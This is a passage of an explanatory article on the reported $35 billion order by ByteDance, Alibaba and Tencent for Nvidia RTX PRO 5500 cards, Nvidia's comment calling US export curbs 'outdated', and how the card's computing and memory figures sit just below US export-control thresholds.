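# Nvidia's "outdated" export curbs comment on the $35 billion Chinese order for RTX PRO 5500 cards

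## What did the Chinese companies order, and why this card?

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most artificial intelligence developers use to build and run their models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China. In October 2026 Reuters reported that three of China's largest technology companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which the restrictions still allow. Nvidia responded by calling the restrictions "outdated". The card is made for professional desktop computers, but the companies that ordered it run huge data centres.

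### The order

Reuters reported on 20 October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion, or about $11,400 each. ByteDance owns TikTok, Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group that also develops the Qwen AI models, and Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reproduces the Reuters story.

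Three million cards at $11,400 each come to $34.2 billion, so a $35 billion order at that price would be about 3.07 million cards, which fits the description "more than three million". In November, TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reported a listing of $17,999 for the same card. At that price, three million cards would come to $54 billion. The $35 billion figure is therefore based on the price reported for these Chinese customers, which is well below what a single buyer might pay in a shop.

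Reuters relied on three people who asked not to be named because they were not authorized to speak to the media. Two described the three companies' order and its value, two gave the price per card, and two put total orders from all customers in China at more than six million. All three said the companies wanted the cards mainly to run finished AI models, and that Nvidia had told customers and partners it could not guarantee delivery. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026), a summary on the website ChinaTechNews.com.

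Other reporting makes the account more credible without confirming its numbers. Three weeks earlier, AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, whose own two sources said China's industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report their plans to buy this card. In December, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, by the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), put reported Chinese orders at more than ten million cards in total. Neither story gives a breakdown by company, so the figure of three million for these three buyers still comes from only two people.

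Nvidia had not begun to deliver the card when Reuters published its story. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, it had told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Some coverage blurred the difference between an order and a sale. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* said the companies were reportedly spending the money, whereas Reuters wrote only of a "potential combined value". It is unclear how much of that value Nvidia will collect, because it planned to make far fewer cards than Chinese customers had requested. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a much lower estimate of deliveries. Buyers who expect to receive a small part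 of what they request also have a reason to request more than they need, so the order may overstate what the three companies would buy if the cards were plentiful.

### Training, inference and two kinds of chip

A GPU carries out thousands of calculations at the same time. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires computing the colour of millions of points at once. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and building or using it mostly involves multiplying and adding those numbers. That work also splits into many small calculations, so GPUs suit it too.

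Developers use the chips for training and inference. To train a model, a developer feeds it large amounts of data, such as text, and adjusts its parameters a little at a time until its predictions improve. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results continually because each works on a share of the same calculation, and slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, such as questions to a chatbot. It generally takes less computing power than training, though a company with hundreds of millions of users still needs a lot.

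For inference, the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than its speed of calculation. A language model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Memory size limits how large a model the chip can hold, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move to and from memory each second, limits how fast it can read the parameters.

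A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). If the model uses every parameter for each token, a chip with a bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second can read the parameters 20 times a second, so it can generate at most about 20 tokens a second for one user. Operators get far more total output from a chip by answering many users at once, because one read of the parameters serves them all, but bandwidth still limits how quickly each user sees a reply.

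Nvidia sells GPUs for both kinds of work in several forms. A data-centre accelerator, such as its H200 or B300, has very fast memory stacked beside the processor, and direct high-speed links that let a company join thousands of accelerators into one machine. A workstation card goes into the kind of powerful desktop computer that engineers, designers and film studios use. It has the same cheaper type of memory as video game cards.

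Nvidia's line between data-centre and desktop GPUs is not strict. When it announced its RTX PRO Blackwell series in March 2025, it listed one version of the RTX PRO 6000 as a data-centre GPU and others as desktop GPUs. Nvidia also intends the RTX PRO 5500 for rack-mounted workstations, according to the Chinese portal 中华网 in *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). A company that filled a hall with these cards would therefore be using them much as Nvidia intended.

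### The RTX PRO 5500

The card appeared on Nvidia's website in mid-September 2026, apparently without a press release. In *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, Lilly (2026) relayed the specifications from the product page. The card belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia designs that also includes the B300. It has 84 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second and 21,760 processing cores, and it draws up to 600 watts. It has as many cores as the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has only 32 GB of memory. The extra memory makes the RTX PRO 5500 interesting for AI, since the 70 GB model in the example above would fit on it but not on the gaming card.

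TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026) places the card between the RTX PRO 5000 and the RTX PRO 6000 in Nvidia's range. Nvidia lists the workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB of memory and 1,792 GB per second of bandwidth at the same 600 watts. The RTX PRO 5500 has an eighth less memory than that flagship and about 22% less bandwidth. An operator can split the RTX PRO 5500 into two isolated parts with up to 42 GB each, which is useful for running two smaller models side by side.

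The card is weaker at exchanging data with other cards. The specifications 中华网 relayed include no direct high-speed link like those between data-centre accelerators. Without one, cards have to exchange data through ordinary computer and network connections, which are much slower.

The table compares the RTX PRO 5500 with the RTX 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia cut down for China in 2025, and with two data-centre accelerators, the H200 and B300. Nvidia published the memory figures for both accelerators. The RTX 6000D comparison comes from Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, which drew on product specifications.

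| Chip | Type | Generation | Memory and bandwidth | Sale to China under US rules, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation card | Blackwell | 84 GB, 1,398 GB/s | Allowed |
| RTX 6000D | Workstation card | Blackwell | Performs similarly to the RTX PRO 5500 | Designed to stay within US limits |
| H200 | Data-centre accelerator | Hopper (older) | 141 GB, 4,800 GB/s | Licence, case by case |
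| B300 | Data-centre accelerator | Blackwell | 288 GB, 8,000 GB/s | Barred |

The H200 comes from an older generation than the RTX PRO 5500 but reads its memory about 3.4 times as fast, and the B300 reads its memory 5.7 times as fast as the RTX PRO 5500. For the 70 GB model in the example, the maximum speed for one user would rise from about 20 tokens a second on the RTX PRO 5500 to about 69 on the H200 and 114 on the B300.

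### Why the companies wanted it

Chinese companies would presumably have preferred Nvidia's faster chips, but US export controls bar Nvidia from selling them the B300, and the US government reviews H200 exports case by case and attaches conditions to the licences. The RTX PRO 5500 is below the limits at which Nvidia needs a licence, and Reuters counted it among the most powerful Nvidia chips still available to Chinese buyers.

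That alone does not explain the rush, because much the same was true of the RTX 6000D. Nvidia launched that card in mid-2025 to meet the US limits, and Chinese firms showed little interest in it. Two of the Reuters sources attributed the change to the buyers' expectations, as Stan reported. In 2025 the companies hoped that Washington would soon let them buy something better, so they saw little reason to fill their data centres with a cut-down card. By autumn 2026 the restrictions were still in place, computing capacity was still scarce, and that hope had faded. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Chinese government's own decisions on Nvidia purchases also affected what the companies could order.

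The compromise was easier to accept because the cards were meant for inference. Each card can hold its own copy of a model and answer requests by itself, so slow links between cards do little harm as long as the model fits into 84 GB. Larger models have to be split across several cards, which makes the speed of the links matter more. The cards are also expensive to run. Three million of them at 600 watts each would draw 1.8 gigawatts at full load, before cooling, and a buyer needs several to match the memory bandwidth of one B300.

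The companies may use the cards for training as well as inference. Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, published by The Information on 2 December 2026, cited three people with direct knowledge who said that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had found they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. 정 added that the companies had run early tests with the RTX PRO 5500 and found it usable for the first and most demanding stage of training, though only small models were involved. Linking so many cards also raises power consumption and operating costs. In October, the Reuters sources had said that the buyers planned to use the cards mainly for inference. The tests do not contradict that, but they show that the cards are not technically limited to inference.

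## What exactly did Nvidia say, and do the curbs explain the shortage?

Nvidia called the US restrictions "outdated". The restrictions help to explain why Chinese companies want the RTX PRO 5500, but not why Nvidia expects to deliver so few of the cards. According to the people who spoke to Reuters, Nvidia told its customers that supply was short because demand far exceeded the number of cards it planned to make.

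### One quoted word

The comment became public on 20 October 2026, the day of the Reuters story. Stan, writing for the technology news site The Next Web, put "outdated" in quotation marks in a headline that afternoon. The headline quotes only that word and names no speaker, so it does not show who at Nvidia made the comment or to which news organisation. One word is also weak evidence that the company made a detailed argument.

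*Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that a spokesperson acknowledged growing demand and that the companies had not officially confirmed the orders. The article is weak evidence for what Nvidia said because it does not name the spokesperson and misstates supply in the same paragraph. It describes three million cards as a capacity that Nvidia would reach only by 2027, whereas the Reuters source gave that number as the most Nvidia could make during 2027.

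Calling the export curbs outdated implies that circumstances have changed since officials wrote them, but doesn't specify how. A company can make this complaint without objecting in principle to governments limiting some chip exports. Chips that were exceptional when the rules were written may have become ordinary, or Chinese companies may now be able to buy good enough chips at home. Nvidia would need performance figures to support the first claim and evidence about its Chinese competitors to support the second.

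The word "outdated" also doesn't specify how the rules should change. Nvidia has an obvious interest in looser rules, but someone who wanted tighter controls could also call the current ones outdated, because they bar the B300 while letting Chinese companies order RTX PRO 5500 desktop cards by the million for AI work. The comment doesn't confirm the orders either, since a company can criticise the rules that affect a sale without acknowledging the sale.

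Nvidia had described its difficulties more fully three weeks earlier, when news emerged that Beijing might let large companies buy this same card. *中國或將對英偉達開放市場* (2026), a report by the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社), paraphrased Nvidia as saying that American companies faced both US export controls and Chinese limits on imports of American products. If the paraphrase is accurate, Nvidia did not blame US rules alone. Looser US rules would not guarantee sales, because the Chinese government could still stop its companies from buying.

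### What the headlines added

Stan's headline for link previews was "Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s". The headline leaves unclear what Nvidia blamed the curbs for, since a $35 billion order is hardly bad news for the seller. Readers could take it to be the shortage of cards, customers having to settle for a weaker product, or the business Nvidia had lost in China.

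The summary that accompanies the headline adds that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, so the most natural reading of the two together is that Nvidia blamed the rules for the shortage. The quoted word "outdated" does not support that, and in the article Stan attributed the shortage to demand far above planned production. The headline at the top of the article contains neither "blames" nor "outdated".

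Other outlets emphasized different points. Tom's Hardware led in October with the size of the order and the warning that Nvidia could fill only 10% of it. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) ran a post by the technology account Bianews titled *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* ("Nvidia wins $35 billion in chip orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent"). In December, 정 wrote in a headline that China had secured the GPUs in bulk, although Nvidia did not plan to start commercial deliveries until 2027. A reader who saw only these headlines could believe that the cards were sold, that they had arrived, or that US rules were holding them up.

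### Why most of the cards will not arrive

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has to divide its share of TSMC's capacity among its products. Two of the Reuters sources expected Nvidia to give much of that capacity from 2027 to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres, as Stan reported. The Free Press Journal strengthened "much" to "most". This is the sources' expectation, not an announced plan, and TSMC declined to comment to Reuters. Prioritising Rubin would make commercial sense, since data-centre chips are Nvidia's main business.

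All three Reuters sources said that Chinese demand far exceeded planned production, but the more precise figures came from one person each, according to BNN Bloomberg's copy of the story. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of the quantities they requested, and another said the company had indicated it could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027. 凤凰网 introduced the three million figure as a limit that Nvidia had announced, but further down attributed it to a single source.

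The production limit alone cannot explain why only 5% to 10% of the Chinese orders would be filled. If Nvidia made three million cards in 2027, its maximum output, and sent them all to China, it could fill about half of the six million orders there. Filling 5% to 10% would take only 300,000 to 600,000 cards, or 10% to 20% of that output.

The gap has several possible explanations. Nvidia may have promised most of the cards to customers in other countries, or it may expect to make far fewer than three million. The source gave no period for the 5% to 10%, so it may cover only early deliveries. US rules don't explain this part of the shortfall well, because Nvidia needs no licence to send the card to China.

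The table shows the reported shares as numbers of cards and dollar amounts, based on the reported price of $11,400 per card and round numbers for the orders.

| Assumption | Cards delivered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent receive 5% to 10% of three million | 150,000 to 300,000 | $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion |
| All Chinese customers receive 5% to 10% of six million | 300,000 to 600,000 | $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion |
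| All Chinese customers receive 1% of six million | 60,000 | $0.7 billion |
| China receives the entire maximum output for 2027 | 3 million | $34.2 billion |

The first row is based on the assumption that the three companies would receive the same share as everyone else, which may be wrong. 凤凰网 noted that the 5% to 10% described what partners might receive, not the share of any particular company, and the largest buyers may be able to negotiate priority. Even so, the $35 billion in the headlines is ten to twenty times what Nvidia would collect from the three companies at those rates.

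All of these were forecasts about a product that was not yet on sale. On 21 October, according to 凤凰网, Nvidia's page for the card still read "coming soon", with no public price.

### The 1% report

A lower estimate followed within two weeks. On 4 November, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia could fulfil only 1% of China's orders. The estimate came from Bloomberg, whose unnamed sources said that "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards would arrive over the next few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gave the period as four months, ending in early 2027, and attributed the limit to Nvidia's production capacity.

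The Tom's Hardware headline left out the time limit, which makes a large difference. Commercial deliveries were not due to begin until about halfway through a four-month period starting in early November. If 60,000 cards arrived in January and February and Nvidia kept up that pace, it would deliver 360,000 in a year, or 6% of six million. This rough figure falls within the 5% to 10% that the Reuters source had given, so the November report need not mean that supply had worsened since the October one.

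Orders had not doubled either, although Tom's Hardware wrote that the amount had risen from $35 billion to $70 billion, at $11,000 per card. The $35 billion covered only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while the $70 billion also included other Chinese buyers. Reuters had already put total Chinese orders above six million cards in October, which at $11,400 each comes to at least $68 billion, close to Bloomberg's total.

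There seems to have been a real increase by December, when 정 said that Chinese orders exceeded ten million cards and that Nvidia planned to make six million over the next one to two years. Making six million over two years would match the Reuters source's maximum of three million a year, while making them in one year would double it. Even if all six million went to China, they would fill at most 60% of the orders.

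### How the curbs affect the shortage

The US curbs contribute to the card's shortage mainly by increasing demand for it. Orders that might otherwise go to the faster B300 or H200 go to this desktop card instead.

New restrictions may have added to demand, which could account for part of the rise from six million to ten million, though the timing is the only evidence. Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia's advanced chips in data centres abroad, 정 wrote. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, extended its licence requirement to AI chips bound for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. A company that can no longer count on renting has more reason to buy its own cards.

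If Washington lifted all its restrictions and Nvidia's production plans stayed the same, many Chinese buyers would probably switch to better chips, and the shortage of the RTX PRO 5500 would shrink. But TSMC makes Nvidia's data-centre chips too, so Chinese companies would compete for them with customers in the United States and elsewhere, and might get better hardware. Nvidia's total supply would not rise just because the rules had changed.

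If Nvidia made nine million of the cards in 2027 and set aside two thirds of them for China, it could fill the orders for six million cards that Reuters reported, without any change to the restrictions it calls outdated.

Nvidia could still argue that export rules hold down its production plans indirectly, because it has to reserve manufacturing capacity well in advance and the rules could change before the chips are ready. Weak demand for the RTX 6000D also gave it reason to be cautious about planning millions more cards for China. This argument is plausible, but Chinese import limits could just as easily leave Nvidia with cards it cannot sell. The argument also differs from the explanation Nvidia reportedly gave its customers, which was about planned production. If Nvidia does give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, that will be a commercial decision that no export rule requires.

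## Which export rules did Nvidia mean, and are they old?

Nvidia did not name a rule in its comment. On 20 October 2026, two limits mainly determined which chips the company could send to China without a licence. The US government set the first, on computing power, in 2022 and tightened it in 2023, and it introduced the second, on memory bandwidth, in April 2025. A rule from January 2026 covers licences for stronger chips such as the H200. The RTX PRO 5500 appears to fall just below the limits on computing power and bandwidth, so Nvidia most likely meant those, though it could have meant the export rules as a whole.

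### The first limits, October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* linked advanced chips and supercomputers to China's military modernisation.

An exporter needed a licence for a chip that both scored at least 4,800 for computing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020 that scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 GB per second.

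Nvidia could therefore keep a chip's full computing power and slow its links, as it did with the A800 and H800, which it made for China. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth or how many permitted chips a customer could buy.

One provision does limit chips based on a system's total computing power. Exporters need a licence for chips they know will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 200 petaflops (200 million billion calculations per second) with 32-bit numbers, or 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

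### Total processing performance and performance density, October 2023

A year later BIS dropped the condition on links, because it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, introduced two measures that still apply. One is total processing performance (TPP):

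TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip whose data sheet lists 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one listed at 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

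Many chips can skip some of the zeros in a model, which Nvidia calls sparsity, and this doubles the speed advertised on the data sheet. BIS also excludes this gain from TPP, which counts only "dense" calculation, in which the chip skips nothing.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area covers logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in all of today's leading chips. BIS added this measure to stop companies from buying many small data-centre chips that together would match a restricted one.

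The table gives the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres. For the upper tier, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for China. For the lower tier, an exception let exporters ship if they notified BIS in advance and the government did not object within 25 days.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
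| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

### Why data-centre chips face lower limits

A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from these rules if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the exporter needs a licence or must go through the 25-day notification.

Without this exemption, the density limits would cover ordinary gaming cards. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070, a mid-range card, has a TPP of 1,976 and a die of 263 square millimetres, for a density of 7.5. A data-centre chip with those figures would fall in the upper tier with Nvidia's most powerful accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it wanted to keep the new limits from covering more and more non-data-centre chips over time.

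The distinction also has a technical basis. Buyers can combine many small data-centre accelerators through their fast links, so limiting only the size of each chip would achieve little. Gaming and workstation cards are much harder to combine. But the exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a chip, and a customer may use it differently. In 2023, BIS asked the public how to refine the exemption.

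The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, because BIS had found Chinese firms buying chips through them. It did not restrict renting computing power from foreign data centres, though BIS asked for comments on that.

### The H20 and the limit on memory, April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 data-centre accelerator to stay within the 2023 limits. Its TPP was 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The limits did not cover memory bandwidth, however, and the H20 could read its memory at 4,000 GB per second. The chip was slow for training but, because of its fast memory, good for inference.

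BIS changed other parts of the rules before it dealt with this gap. In December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast stacked memory that accelerators use. In January 2025 it added checks on chip manufacturing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A month later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the same entry in the control list. Another BIS rule from January 2025 extended controls to large clusters of chips worldwide and to the parameters of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

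In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion. The new requirement added a bandwidth limit and left the TPP limits unchanged, although Morales, in *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China*, described it as a lower performance threshold. The government later licensed some H20 sales.

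Officials introduced this requirement through letters to companies, so the exact limits did not appear in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told its Chinese customers a chip needed a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB per second, its bandwidth to other components reached 1,100 GB per second, or the two together reached 1,700 GB per second.

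Those figures are the best public evidence for the limit of about 1.4 terabytes per second that news reports mentioned in 2025. They come second-hand from an Nvidia competitor, but Nvidia's products fit them closely.

### The licensing rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. It did not remove the licence requirement for any chip. JD Supra connects the rule to President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales.

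The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, so it qualifies. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second. BIS seems to have based the new limits on chips already on the market, as it did with the A100 in 2022. The B300 exceeds both limits.

The rule counts memory of every kind, including the cheaper type on workstation cards, and it is much more specific than the earlier ones about who may use a chip and how:

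- A US laboratory with no stake in the sale has to test a sample from each shipment.
- The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them.
- The combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product sold for use in the United States.
- Chinese buyers have to screen remote users, and the exporter has to identify intended remote users in China and several other countries.

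These conditions apply only to chips that need a licence. So does the requirement, in the application rules as of August 2026, that exporters report the total TPP of their orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security also generally limits a licence to the quantity on the purchase order. Chips below the licence limits have no such cap, whether the customer orders one chip or three million.

### How the RTX PRO 5500 fits under the computing limit

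The official specifications that Lilly and 中华网 relayed do not include an AI speed for the RTX PRO 5500, so its TPP has to be estimated from related cards. The card uses the GB202 chip, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). TechRadar says the configuration matches the GeForce RTX 5090's.

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", a figure for 4-bit operations with sparsity. Halving it gives 1,676 trillion dense operations per second, and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704. If the RTX PRO 5500 were as fast, its TPP would be 40% above the limit of 4,800.

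Nvidia had already solved this problem for gamers with the GeForce RTX 5090D, which it made for China. The card has the same number of cores as the RTX 5090 but only 2,375 AI TOPS, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*. The article calls this a 70% reduction, but it is 29%. The same calculation gives a TPP of 4,750, about 1% below the limit.

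If Nvidia slowed the RTX PRO 5500 in the same way, that card also has a TPP of 4,750. This figure is inferred from the shared chip and core count and has not been published. The upper limit is more certain, because a TPP below 4,800 requires fewer than 2,400 AI TOPS on Nvidia's scale. The only other way to export the card without a licence would be the notification procedure, under which the government can object.

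The table applies the calculation to five cards that use the GB202. The AI speed figures for the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 5000 come from Nvidia.

| Card | AI TOPS | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1,792 GB/s |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 1,792 GB/s |
| GeForce RTX 5090D | 2,375 | 4,750 | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Below 2,400 | Probably about 4,750 | 1,398 GB/s |
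| RTX PRO 5000 | 2,064 | 4,128 | 1,344 GB/s |

The card would fail the test if BIS treated it as a data-centre product. Axiom Gaming's *RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell* gives the GB202 a die area of 750 square millimetres, so the card's estimated TPP of 4,750 means a performance density of 6.3. That is above the 5.92 threshold for the upper tier. A data-centre chip of this size would need a TPP below 2,400, about half the card's estimated figure, to fall outside both tiers.

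Nvidia can therefore sell the card freely only if it counts as a workstation product. The name "Workstation Edition" supports that classification. But BIS could argue that Nvidia markets the chip for data centres, citing the rack mounting that 中华网 reported and the data-centre version of the RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same GB202 design. The orders would not settle the question, because the exemption depends on how the seller designs and markets the product.

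The supercomputer provision could still apply to some buyers. At the RTX 5090's speed for 32-bit calculations, about 1,900 cards would reach 200 petaflops. If Nvidia knew a customer would join that many into one system within 41,600 cubic feet, it might need a licence for the sale even though each card is exempt. A company that runs separate copies of a model on separate cards could argue more convincingly that it is not building a supercomputer.

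### Does the memory limit explain 1,398 GB per second?

Nvidia almost certainly designed the card to stay under the reported bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB per second. The card's bandwidth is 2 GB per second below that limit, and its memory seems to run more slowly than it could.

Memory bandwidth depends on the number of data lines between the chip and its memory and on the speed of each line. The RTX 5090 has 512 lines, each carrying 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 GB per second. Lilly reported that the manufacturer PNY lists 416 lines for the RTX PRO 5500, though he suspected the true number might be 448. At the RTX 5090's speed per line, 416 lines would provide 1,456 GB per second and 448 would provide 1,568, both above the limit. To get 1,398 GB per second, Nvidia has to run each line at about 26.9 gigabits per second with 416 lines or 25 with 448.

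Nvidia's earlier products for China further suggest that it was designing around the April bandwidth threshold. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX 6000D also had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second, just below that threshold. The RTX 5090D already complied with the TPP limit, but Morales relayed a claim from Chinese social media, which Nvidia had not confirmed, that the company had cancelled undelivered orders for it after the April change. That August, Nvidia released a second version with the same AI speed but with memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 to 1,344 GB per second, which a limit on computing power would not explain.

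The RTX PRO 5500 also passes the other tests Intel reportedly described. Its standard connection to the rest of the computer carries about 128 GB per second in both directions combined, which brings its total bandwidth to roughly 1,526 GB per second, below the 1,700 limit.

Nvidia therefore seems to have fitted the card to two limits of different ages. When Nvidia made its comment, the limit on computing power was four years old, counting from the first use of the number 4,800, and the limit on memory was 18 months old.

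### In what sense are the rules outdated?

The best argument for calling the rules "outdated" is that the computing limit has not changed while chips have improved. In 2022 Nvidia's best data-centre accelerator, the H100, had a TPP 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. The B300's TPP is more than ten times the limit. The limit once kept Chinese buyers one generation behind Nvidia's best chips and now keeps them several generations behind.

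Gaming cards are weaker evidence. The RTX 5090 is above the limit, but so was the RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched the same month BIS announced the first controls. HotHardware reports that Nvidia responded by selling China the RTX 4090D, which has 14,592 cores instead of the 4090's 16,384. BIS could therefore see in 2023 that the best consumer cards would exceed 4,800, and it chose the notification procedure for them.

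The rules also depend more on the performance of each chip than on totals. Three million RTX PRO 5500 cards with a TPP of 4,750 each would have the same combined TPP as about 900,000 H200s, and about as much combined memory bandwidth as 870,000. This comparison overstates the cards' usefulness for large training runs because the links between them are slow, but it is fairer for inference. A Chinese company could get an H200 only under a licence and within the cap on total exports, while US rules do not limit the number of RTX PRO 5500s.

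A third complaint is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed its rules for training, while demand has moved towards inference. BIS introduced the 2023 limits under a heading about controlling chips "for AI training", and neither TPP nor performance density includes memory. The H20 showed the weakness of leaving memory out. It had about half the estimated TPP of the RTX PRO 5500 but 2.9 times its memory bandwidth, so it could answer a single user's request much faster. Still, BIS had written about the "development and deployment" of AI models from the start, and the April 2025 limit covers memory directly.

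Only the complaint about fixed limits clearly supports what Nvidia wants, because rules that counted total computing power or covered inference more fully would probably restrict the RTX PRO 5500 too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly amended the rules Nvidia called outdated, most recently nine months before the comment. In its 2024 *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, BIS explained that it was updating its rules to keep up with rapid changes in AI. When BIS loosened its policy on the H200, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, made an argument close to Nvidia's. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology," he said in a BIS press release.

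This reply refutes the claim that Washington wrote the rules in 2022 and then neglected them. It is a weaker answer to complaints about the 4,800 limit, which BIS kept through all those amendments. Even the newest rule may become outdated quickly because, according to its summary, the case-by-case review covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A new chip with the same performance would apparently not qualify.

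Whether an old limit is outdated depends on its purpose. If the US government wants to keep China from building particular military systems, 4,800 could remain a sensible limit for years, since those systems do not need more computing power when Nvidia releases a faster chip. If it wants to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, the limit should rise as American chips improve. BIS has given both reasons. In 2023 it emphasised weapons and military planning, while in January 2026 it wrote of maintaining US "technological superiority".

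## Did the curbs cost Nvidia the Chinese market?

Nvidia objects to the effects of the curbs as well as their age. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that the curbs took the Chinese market from an American company and gave it to Chinese rivals. Shipment data partly support this. Nvidia's share has fallen steeply, while Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group that designs the Ascend AI chips, has grown fast. But Nvidia was still China's largest supplier in the first half of 2026, and by then the Chinese government had blocked several Nvidia chips that US rules allowed.

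### Huang's claim

Reuters, in a report reproduced by BNN Bloomberg, paraphrased Huang as saying that the restrictions reduced Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre chip market "from a near monopoly to effectively nothing". In an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Huang said that before the controls "we had about 95% market share". The figure is Nvidia's own, and the quoted remark does not specify a year or a set of products.

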